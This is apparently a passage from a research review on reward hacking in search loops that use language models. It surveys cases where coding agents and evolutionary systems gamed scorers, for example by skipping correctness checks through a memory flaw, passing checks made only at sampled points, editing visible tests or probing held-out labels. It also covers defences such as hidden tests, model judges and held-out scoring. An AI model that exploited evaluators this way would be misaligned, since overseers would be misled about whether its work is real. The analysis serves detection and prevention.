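The rates can also change during a run. Once the search has used up the easy improvements, g might fall from 0.09 to 0.001 while h stays at 0.01. The next success would then have a 91% chance of being an exploit. This shift could contribute to the widening gap between public and private gains in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*.

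Comparing searches by their number of proposals also favours the informed proposer, because the count ignores that each of its proposals takes more resources. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They note that a model call usually takes vastly more resources than changing a graph slightly and scoring it, so a search that uses a language model often tries thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than an ordinary local search.

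If scoring is fast and a model call takes as long as making 1,000 random changes, the 10,000 blind proposals in the table take as long as 10 informed ones. Blind search then finds its exploit in a tenth of the time the informed proposer needs. But if the scorer takes an hour per candidate, the time spent writing candidates hardly matters, and the informed proposer is about 100 times faster.

### Exploits from random mutation

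Blind search can find a flaw quickly when the flaw is easy to reach. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. In one, from 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that stops an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. The score rewarded low forces on the aircraft and its pilot.

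Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They created a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero and landings that would have destroyed the aircraft received top scores.

In another case, MIT Lincoln Labs tested GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software, on a broken sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the sorting program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

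Lehman and colleagues observe that a loophole is often simpler to reach than the intended result. To stop an aircraft gently, the software has to adjust the pressure throughout the landing, but to overflow the calculation it only has to create an enormous force. For a blind search on such a problem, h can be larger than g, in which case an exploit usually comes before any real improvement.

These anecdotes can't show how common such problems are. Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, and researchers had little reason to submit a run in which nothing surprising happened.

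### Exploits from language models

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models in an evolutionary loop to write faster kernels for graphics processors. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that the system had sometimes used a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI acknowledged the exploit in a statement quoted by *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

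*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar flaw in KernelBench, which Weco AI also used. The scorer runs a correct reference kernel just before the candidate, so a candidate could pick up the reference's results without doing the calculation. The scorer also doesn't vary the size and memory layout of its test inputs, and it accepted a kernel whose threads could interfere with one another.

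A later paper from the company, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), suggests how much such flaws can matter. Its evolutionary loop reached an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but the average fell to 1.49 times when Lange and colleagues excluded tasks with known flaws. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times. KernelBench's flaws include slow reference programs as well as weak correctness checks, so part of the drop may come from removing tasks where the reference was easy to beat.

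The loop gave its language models up to five kernels that had passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest. An exploit with a huge false speedup would therefore appear last, in the position that Yang and colleagues suspected had the most influence in OPRO.

None of this shows that the models understood the flaws. GenProg's empty list came from blind search, but it would look like deliberate cheating if a language model had written it. A list of exploits also isn't enough to calculate h, which requires the number of proposals that were not exploits.

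Georgiev and colleagues describe a similar "cheating phenomenon" with AlphaEvolve. It exploited scorers that checked a condition only at certain points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the scorer checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10πx) equals 0 at every checked point and −1 halfway between them, so it passes. Other exploits relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the problem setup.

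The language model may have had little to do with finding such a gap. When Georgiev and colleagues only wanted a good solution, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for one. Each program ran for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and could test millions of candidates without another model call. A model could write a search program without trying to exploit the scorer, and the program's numerical search could still find the gap between the checked points. Blind search would then have found the exploit, even though an informed model wrote the program.

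Georgiev and colleagues also compared a cheap model with a more capable one on an autocorrelation inequality. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, and the ratio tended to be larger on harder problems. A more capable model therefore seems to raise g, but the comparison doesn't measure h.

Suppose the cheap model has h = 0.01 and g = 0.045, so an exploit comes first 18% of the time. If the better model doubles only g, that chance falls to 10%. If it doubles both, the chance stays at 18%, but the average wait for an exploit falls from 100 proposals to 50. Stronger models have smaller gaps in SpecBench, which would fit a rise in g but doesn't show whether h stayed the same.

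### Loopholes in written rules

The SocioHack benchmark comes closer to measuring how quickly informed proposers find flaws, because its designers know what many of the flaws are. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built it from 72 simulated sets of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations as they stood before lawmakers, courts or companies closed certain loopholes. A search gets credit for finding a loophole if one of its plans exploits the weakness that a later amendment was meant to fix.

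In one example, based on the rules for airline tickets, a traveller earns 50 points for arriving and one point for every dollar saved. The cheapest plan may be to book a flight beyond the real destination and get off at the connection, which is called hidden-city ticketing. One plan from the benchmark combined this with several other tricks and matched nine of the ten known amendments.

Another 20 sets of rules contain loopholes that Liu and colleagues planted. In one, a school system is rewarded for its graduation rate, which it can raise by pushing weak students out. The last 20 keep the same logic and rewards but move the scenarios to invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

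Liu and colleagues compared four kinds of search, all using the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B and 60 plans per set of rules.

| Search | What changes during the search | Historical rules | Planted loopholes, realistic setting | Planted loopholes, invented world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training by reinforcement learning | The model's weights and a list of closed loopholes | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
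| Independent sampling | Nothing | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary prompting | The population of plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Iterative prompting | A list of closed loopholes | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

The figures are the average share of known loopholes that each search found. Training led on the historical rules, evolutionary prompting narrowly led on the realistic planted loopholes, and independent sampling led on the fictional ones. Each planted group has 20 sets of rules, so one set can move the average by up to five points, and small differences mean little. Independent sampling and evolutionary prompting practically tied on the historical rules. If every set has ten known loopholes, as the airline rules do, they differ by one loophole out of 320.

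Iterative prompting did worst on the historical rules, but this doesn't show how well loops like OPRO would do. The iterative prompt contained the new constraints that closed earlier loopholes, but no list of earlier plans and their scores. Evolutionary prompting, an adaptation of EvoPrompt, is closer to OPRO because it selects plans by score.

All four searches used an informed proposer. Each prompt gave the background, the actor's role, the constraints and the full scoring criteria, and told the model to write a high-scoring plan. It did not tell the model to look for loopholes. Liu and colleagues withheld the list of actions that the simulator recognizes and the rules for how each action changes the outcome, so the prompts showed what earned points but not how the simulator would calculate them.

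A separate check suggests that the model had not worked out the hidden part of the scorer. Liu and colleagues asked it which of two plans for the same prompt would score higher, when one had earned points and the other had not. It chose correctly 53.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing. They take this as evidence that the plans exploited the rules, not the quirks of the simulator. This fits the numerical experiments in which models lost much of their advantage when they could not see what the numbers meant.

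The searches found loopholes quickly. On the historical rules, the first successful strategy from each search matched between 32% and 44% of the known loopholes on average, since one plan can exploit several. If every loophole had the same constant chance h of appearing in a plan, h would have to be about 0.013 for 60 independent plans to find 53.75% of them. Real loopholes vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough average. At the blind rate of 0.0001 from the earlier illustration, 60 proposals would find about 0.6% of them, but that rate is invented, and SocioHack includes no blind search that would provide a measured one.

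The model may have recalled some of the loopholes it found in historical rules, since they were public knowledge and the airline plan even used the term "hidden city." Recall is less likely to explain its success in the invented worlds. Independent sampling found more loopholes in them than in the realistic versions with the same logic, so the model did not need to recognize a real institution.

Experience with loopholes can make a proposer better informed. Liu and colleagues trained the model only on the historical rules and used the planted loopholes to test versions saved during training. The best version found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on those sets. Choosing the best version by its test result somewhat overstates the advantage, but the advantage held on both planted sets.

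Closing a loophole does not stop an informed or a blind proposer from finding another. In five longer training runs on SocioHack, the model kept finding new loopholes for all 100 rounds, although most runs reached their best score early. On the airline rules, the best score came in the first round, before any constraint had closed a loophole. In one of the evolutionary anecdotes, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put every atom at the same point. After physicists corrected their model, the next solution broke another physical law.

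SocioHack can't show whether a search finds an exploit before a real improvement. It counts loopholes but does not measure how often the same searches raised the score through real improvements, so it gives no estimate of g.

### Recognizing an exploit and declining it

Blind search keeps any exploit that scores high enough, whereas a language model could recognize an exploit and propose something else. If it does this for a share q of the exploits it would otherwise have proposed, the rate falls from h to h(1 − q). The next table applies this to the informed proposer from the earlier illustration, with g unchanged.

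| Share of exploits declined | Average wait for an exploit | Chance that an exploit comes first | Chance of an exploit within 500 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 proposals | 10% | 99% |
| 37% | 159 proposals | 6.5% | 96% |
| 90% | 1,000 proposals | 1.1% | 39% |
| 99% | 10,000 proposals | 0.1% | 5% |

In this example, the informed proposer would have to decline 99% of its exploits to be as slow as blind search at producing one. Even if it declines 90%, the loop samples it repeatedly, so a run of 500 proposals has a 39% chance of containing at least one exploit.

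In SocioHack, Liu and colleagues asked the model to judge the loopholes it had found through training, and it flagged an average of 37% as exploitative. It did best when a plan raised an obvious legal or ethical issue, and often missed plans that depended on ambiguous procedures. If this model had declined to use every loophole it recognized as exploitative, most of the exploits would have remained.

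Liu and colleagues found that the model almost never refused when the prompt asked for a high score, but often refused when told to hack the system and find a loophole. A model that reacts mainly to the wording of a request will therefore seldom refuse in a prompted loop, even if it would refuse to produce the same plan when explicitly asked for an exploit.

These results come from a mid-sized open model, and exploits in code may be easier to recognize than loopholes in regulations. But agents in BaitBench often noticed the planted shortcut and used it anyway. On the programming tasks in *EvilGenie*, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code both showed explicit reward hacking. The rates on SWE-bench Pro varied so much between recent models that no single value of q would describe them all.

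Feedback may make a model less likely to decline. *Honesty to Subterfuge* tested gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini, which had been trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. Both could game their task after reflecting on earlier attempts within the prompt, with no change to their weights. The paper concludes that such reflection can uncover rare strategies that a model might not use on its first attempt. A test based on single attempts could therefore underestimate h in a loop.

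The value of declining an exploit also depends on what the proposer offers instead. If it offers an honest improvement, g rises as h falls. If it offers a subtler exploit that it fails to recognize, h falls by less than the share it declined.

### A direct comparison

A direct test would run a blind proposer and an informed one against the same flawed scorer, with the same starting candidates, selection rule, archive and number of scorer calls, so that only the source of new candidates differed. SocioHack holds the rules and the number of plans fixed, but all its proposers are informed. The evolutionary anecdotes involve only blind proposers, while Sakana AI and AlphaEvolve used informed ones on different problems.

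Several proposers would show which kind of knowledge matters.

| Proposer | Information available |
|---|---|
| Random mutation | Scores, used only for selection |
| Language model, with neutral labels in place of names | Past candidates and scores |
| Language model, with the real names and a task description | The same, plus the meaning of the task |
| Language model, with the scorer's code as well | The same, plus how the scorer works |

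The task description would have to stay the same in every version that includes one, because small hints can matter a lot. On one mathematical problem, Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve only that a better construction of a certain size was possible. It immediately found better constructions and eventually matched that size. Such a hint raises g without changing the model.

All the proposers would also have to write the same kind of candidate. SocioHack could add a blind proposer that draws random combinations of actions from its hidden list. Suppose an exploit needs two particular actions, and each random plan includes each action independently with probability one half. A quarter of the plans would then contain both, giving h = 0.25. But the person who wrote the list had already found most of the exploit by including those two actions. A language model that has to invent the plan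 in free text would face a much harder problem, so it should choose from the same list.

To know which candidates are exploits, the experimenters could plant flaws in the scorer, some that a small random change could exploit and some that require understanding the task. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems with planted flaws, made to test ways of monitoring and preventing reward hacking. Each problem description contains a hint, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message, that makes it possible in principle to work out the exploit. Removing the hints from half of the runs would show how much they raise h.

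A held-out evaluation would identify the real improvements, as in the Weco AI experiments. It would have to cover every candidate that raises the score, because testing only the final winner would not show whether a real improvement or an exploit came first. The experimenters could also record the model's reasoning to count the exploits it describes but does not submit.

At the illustrative rates, a few runs of each proposer would probably be enough to compare waiting times, because the averages of 100 and 10,000 proposals are so far apart. Showing that an exploit comes first in 25% of runs with one proposer and 10% with the other would take about 100 runs of each, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The informed proposer would need about 1,000 scorer calls in total. Blind search would need an average of 2,500 proposals per run to reach its first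 success of either kind, or about 250,000 calls in total, so the scorer would have to take little compute to run.

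## Scorers, selection rules and stopping points that limit the divergence

Even if a proposer keeps finding new flaws in the scorer, as it did in SocioHack, a user can limit the damage by changing the rest of the loop. The right change depends on whether the error in the winner's score comes from luck or from a flaw in the scorer.

| Part of the loop | Change | Error it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
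| Scorer | Check each result exactly | Any error in measuring the stated goal | Computing time, and few tasks allow it |
| Scorer | Repair weights, penalties and code | Flaws that someone has anticipated | Trial runs and programming |
| Selection | Score candidates again on fresh data | Luck | Extra scorer calls |
| Selection | Add a different kind of scorer | Flaws that only the first scorer has | Building the second scorer |
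| Stopping | Stop when held-out results stop rising | Late steps that raise only the score | Data the search can't use |
| Detection | Inspect the winners | Exploits that the tests miss | Model calls or human time |

### Checking a result exactly

Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, describe a search with an exact final check. They used AlphaEvolve on MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between groups. To prove that even near-best answers are hard to find, theorists build a gadget, a small structure that translates pieces of a known hard problem into pieces of MAX-4-CUT. AlphaEvolve found a 19-node gadget, and they used it to prove that guaranteeing 98.7% of the best possible answer is NP-hard, down from the previous record of 98.83%.

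A computer can check a gadget completely, and the rest of the proof is an established argument, so a gadget that passes has no proxy gap. The check takes a lot of computation, but AlphaEvolve made it 10,000 times faster, which let the search explore larger gadgets. A faster checker could contain a new flaw, so Nagda and colleagues checked the final gadgets again with the original brute-force algorithm. Other searches could use a fast scorer for most candidates and a slow one for the finalists. The final check would protect the result, but any time the search had spent optimizing for a faulty score would still be lost.

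### Repairing weights, penalties and code

Most tasks have no exact check. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's users, suggests fixes for three common flaws in approximate scorers. It reports no measurements, so these fixes are untested advice.

If a score adds up several sub-scores, the search may raise the easiest one and neglect the others. Suppose a kernel's score is its speedup plus the share of tests it passes. A correct kernel that runs twice as fast scores 2 + 1 = 3, but one that runs four times as fast and fails every test scores 4 + 0 = 4. Google Cloud suggests lowering the weight of the sub-score that dominates, which may take two or three trial runs. With a weight of 0.1 on speed, the correct kernel scores 1.2 and the failing one 0.4. A failing kernel with a false speedup of 50 would still score 5, so it would be safer to reject every kernel that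 fails a test.

A search may also produce solutions that break a rule if the penalty is too small. Suppose a delivery plan earns 1 point per parcel and loses 3 points for each hour that drivers work beyond the legal limit. If drivers deliver five parcels in an extra hour, each illegal hour adds a net 2 points. Google Cloud recommends a much larger penalty and, if that fails, stating in the task description that such plans are invalid whatever their score.

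However, Google Cloud advises users in its guide to evaluators to express even hard limits as soft penalties, because a penalty that shrinks as a program gets closer to obeying the limit gives the search a direction. The two pieces of advice are compatible only if the penalty always outweighs the gain from breaking the limit. A user could also let programs that break the limit serve as parents but never return one as the winner.

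For flaws in the scoring code, Google Cloud recommends several inexpensive checks:

- Reject programs that use commands for inspecting or changing the running system.
- Confirm that the code outside the editable section is unchanged.
- Run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs.
- Treat a run that finishes within microseconds as a sign of stored answers.
- Keep the scoring code in a file that the language model can't see.

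A ban on inspection commands would probably have stopped the Cloudcast exploit that searched the running code for the scorer's functions. These checks might not have stopped the transaction scheduler that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions, because ordinary code could do that. Its scorer needed to check that the schedule included every transaction.

Google Cloud also recommends fixed random seeds, so that a program gets the same score every time. This stops a program from gaining by being scored repeatedly, but one that happens to suit those seeds keeps its advantage throughout the run. The winner still needs a test on new data, which the guide recommends.

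*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* used an even simpler filter on Cloudcast. After the runs, it discarded every program that scored above 0.015, because the exploits typically did. This takes almost no effort, but it would also discard a real breakthrough and keep any exploit that scored below the limit.

### Scoring candidates again

In the earlier example with normal errors, the best of 100 candidates scores 3.55 on average, and half of that is error. If the winner is scored again with a new, independent error, its second score averages only 1.77 and is an unbiased estimate of its true value.

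Scoring the winner again doesn't remove a flaw that both scorings share. Suppose half of the error variance comes from chance and half from a consistent bias in the scorer, such as overrating long answers. The winner then averages 2.66 on the second scoring, which is still 0.89 too high. If all of the error comes from the bias, the second score averages 3.55, the same as the first.

Scoring every candidate several times reduces the effect of luck during the search, but the same budget then covers fewer candidates. The next table shows three ways to divide 100 scorer calls, assuming all the error is luck.

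| Candidates | Scorings of each | Winner's average score | Its true value | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.75 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 4 | 2.20 | 1.76 | 0.44 |

Scoring each candidate four times removes three-quarters of the proxy gap, but the winner is no better. At this noise level, it would make more sense to score many candidates once and rescore only the finalists, as Gideoni and colleagues did with their most promising agent designs.

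Rescoring can change which candidate wins. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search for extra rewards for training reinforcement-learning agents. The search scored each candidate on three random seeds per task, and the finalists were then rescored on ten new seeds. The scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell by 0.10 to 0.18, while those of all three random-search finalists rose by 0.02 to 0.11. The best random-search finalist ended with 0.632, ahead of the best CMA-ES finalist with 0.596. Selecting candidates with lucky scores explains the falls but not the rises, which may come from the change of seeds. Because the new scores also decided the winners, an unbiased estimate of the winners' performance would need another test.

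In prompt searches, much of the gain often carries over to new data. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) compared 17 optimized prompts with their starting versions and found an average gain of 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 on the test examples. Twelve prompts improved on the validation examples, but three of those got worse on the test examples.

Small validation sets are less reliable. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied at 16 correct answers out of 24, then differed by more than eight percentage points on 120 held-out examples. With 24 examples, an accuracy near 67% has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so a tie is very weak evidence that two prompts are equally accurate.

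Keeping a new prompt only if it beats the old one on validation examples may not help much. When Melcer and colleagues tested this on their lying puzzles, checking one new prompt per step was not significantly better than accepting every prompt (p = 0.44), but choosing the best of five was (p = 0.0014). That improvement seems to have come mainly from having more chances to find a good prompt.

A different measure can expose a bias in the judge that fresh data can't. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change. A panel of judges would help only if its members did not share that preference.

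### Hidden scores in research agents

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of both the selection error and the real gain. Its agents compete in 30 past machine-learning competitions. In the ordinary setup, each agent chooses its own validation data and reports its own score, so two programs may be scored on different data, and a bug can produce a perfect score.

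In the new setup, ordinary code splits the labelled data once. Agents train on 80%, a hidden 10% is used to score candidates during the search, and another hidden 10% is used to choose the final submission. The table shows the average percentage of human competitors that the submission beat.

| Scoring | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
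| Fixed hidden scoring | 71.8 | 76.0 |

These figures imply gains of 15.0 and 19.7 points, although the paper's text reports 13.0 and 18.4. With hidden scoring, the chosen submission was about four points below the best one the search had found. Hidden scoring used up a fifth of the training data, but the system still did better.

Choosing the final submission with the search data worked almost as well as choosing it with the separate 10%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent scoring, not memorized data, caused most of the earlier decline. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of consistent data from the effects of hidden labels and outside scoring.

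*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) provides some evidence that consistency matters most. When independent sessions each produced a submission, choosing by the agents' own validation scores gave a result 6.8 points below the best available. In one long session, where the agent could reuse its validation code, the loss was 1.9 points. Running several agents in parallel raised both the best available result and the loss, so the final submission was about as good as before.

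In the Weco AI experiment that evolved research agents, Srikanth and colleagues also used separate public and private scores. Each agent saw the public score while it worked, and the private score decided whether its code replaced the previous version. The final agent did less reward hacking on kernels, and it matched or beat the human-engineered agent on four outside benchmarks. No comparison run selected agents by public scores, so the private score may not have caused either result.

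The same agent had also acquired a rule that penalized candidates far from the median of the top group, which was meant to avoid lucky high scores. Srikanth and colleagues replayed its runs and found that the rule had never changed which candidate won, because it kept the candidates in the same order.

### When to stop

The score can keep rising after true value has peaked, so the user can periodically test the current best candidate on held-out data, stop when the results stop improving, and return the candidate that did best on that data.

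Held-out data becomes a less independent check each time the user consults it. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and the user tests each on 200 held-out problems. The standard error of each measured accuracy is about 3.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 76%, and the extra six points are luck. Consecutive candidates are usually similar, so the real excess would be smaller, but the user would still be selecting on the held-out score.

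Held-out data loses its value as a test faster when feedback is more detailed. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes agents that submitted both possible labels for a held-out example and compared the scores to find the right one. It also describes shortcuts that work on held-out data, so keeping that data secret would not expose them.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, limited this leak by giving a research agent one bit per test, whether the new model had beaten the best so far. For the model at the j-th improvement, the difference between measured and true accuracy is then at most

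ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

except with probability δ. Here n is the number of validation examples, and N is the number of possible answer sequences that could have led to this model. With at most T tests, N is the number of ways to choose j − 1 items from T − 1.

The limit is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, given 5,000 examples, 50 tests and a total error probability of 5% shared among seven improvements. With 200 examples instead of 5,000, the limits rise to 12 and 23 points, so the guarantee is very weak when the held-out set is small.

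Agents with one-bit feedback did as well as agents that saw full scores on all eight datasets that Bertran and colleagues tried. This result may not hold for every proposer, because the older models used in OPRO did better when they saw the scores.

Ordinary searches on large validation sets often overfit very little. Bertran and colleagues saw no overfitting in their normal runs with full scores, and *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) reports that validation and test results improved together over 200 trials, so stopping early would not have helped. But when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize validation performance at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 checkpoints. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) reports a similar divergence when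 prompts could contain copies of validation examples.

The safest rule is to use a final test set only once. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) recommends measuring the starting prompt on held-out data before the search, testing the winner on that data once at the end, and keeping it only if it beats the starting prompt. In the paper's prompt searches, scores rose five to seven points on the 20 cases used for selection, but 47 held-out cases did not confirm those gains. The final test requires only one run of the winner, but with so few cases it can also reject a small real improvement.

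### Looking for exploits directly

*EvilGenie* compared three ways of detecting reward hacking on 154 hard programming problems. The coding agents could edit the visible tests, and up to ten tests per problem were hidden. Human reviewers examined the suspicious programs.

Fourteen programs passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, such as stored answers, and three used rules of thumb that don't solve the problem in general. The other four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's programs also used rules of thumb but passed every test, including the hidden ones.

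A check for edited test files found one changed script and five deleted ones. The changed script belonged to a program that was correct anyway, and the other five were deleted after the tests had finished, so none of these edits caused a false pass.

Model judges, which read the problem and the final program, did best. On clearly specified problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known exploits, while GPT-4.1 made no errors. But the 308 programs used to compare the judges contained only 12 confirmed exploits, and reviewers did not check all the programs that every method had cleared. Judges may do worse on large codebases, where exploits are harder to recognize.

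Hidden tests usually cost less to run than a judge, and persuasive text inside a program doesn't affect their results. In a loop, they could screen the winners, and a judge could then read the suspicious ones. An outside judge also avoids relying on the agent's self-review, which brought no consistent benefit in Weco AI's experiments. But if the judge's verdicts affect which candidates survive, the search can start to exploit the judge too.

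Wahi describes another simple alarm, a test case whose official answer is deliberately wrong. A program that gives this answer probably had access to the answer key. The case has to stay out of the main score, or the loop would reward programs for using the leaked answers. Wahi reports no detection rate for this method, and it would miss exploits that don't use the answer key.
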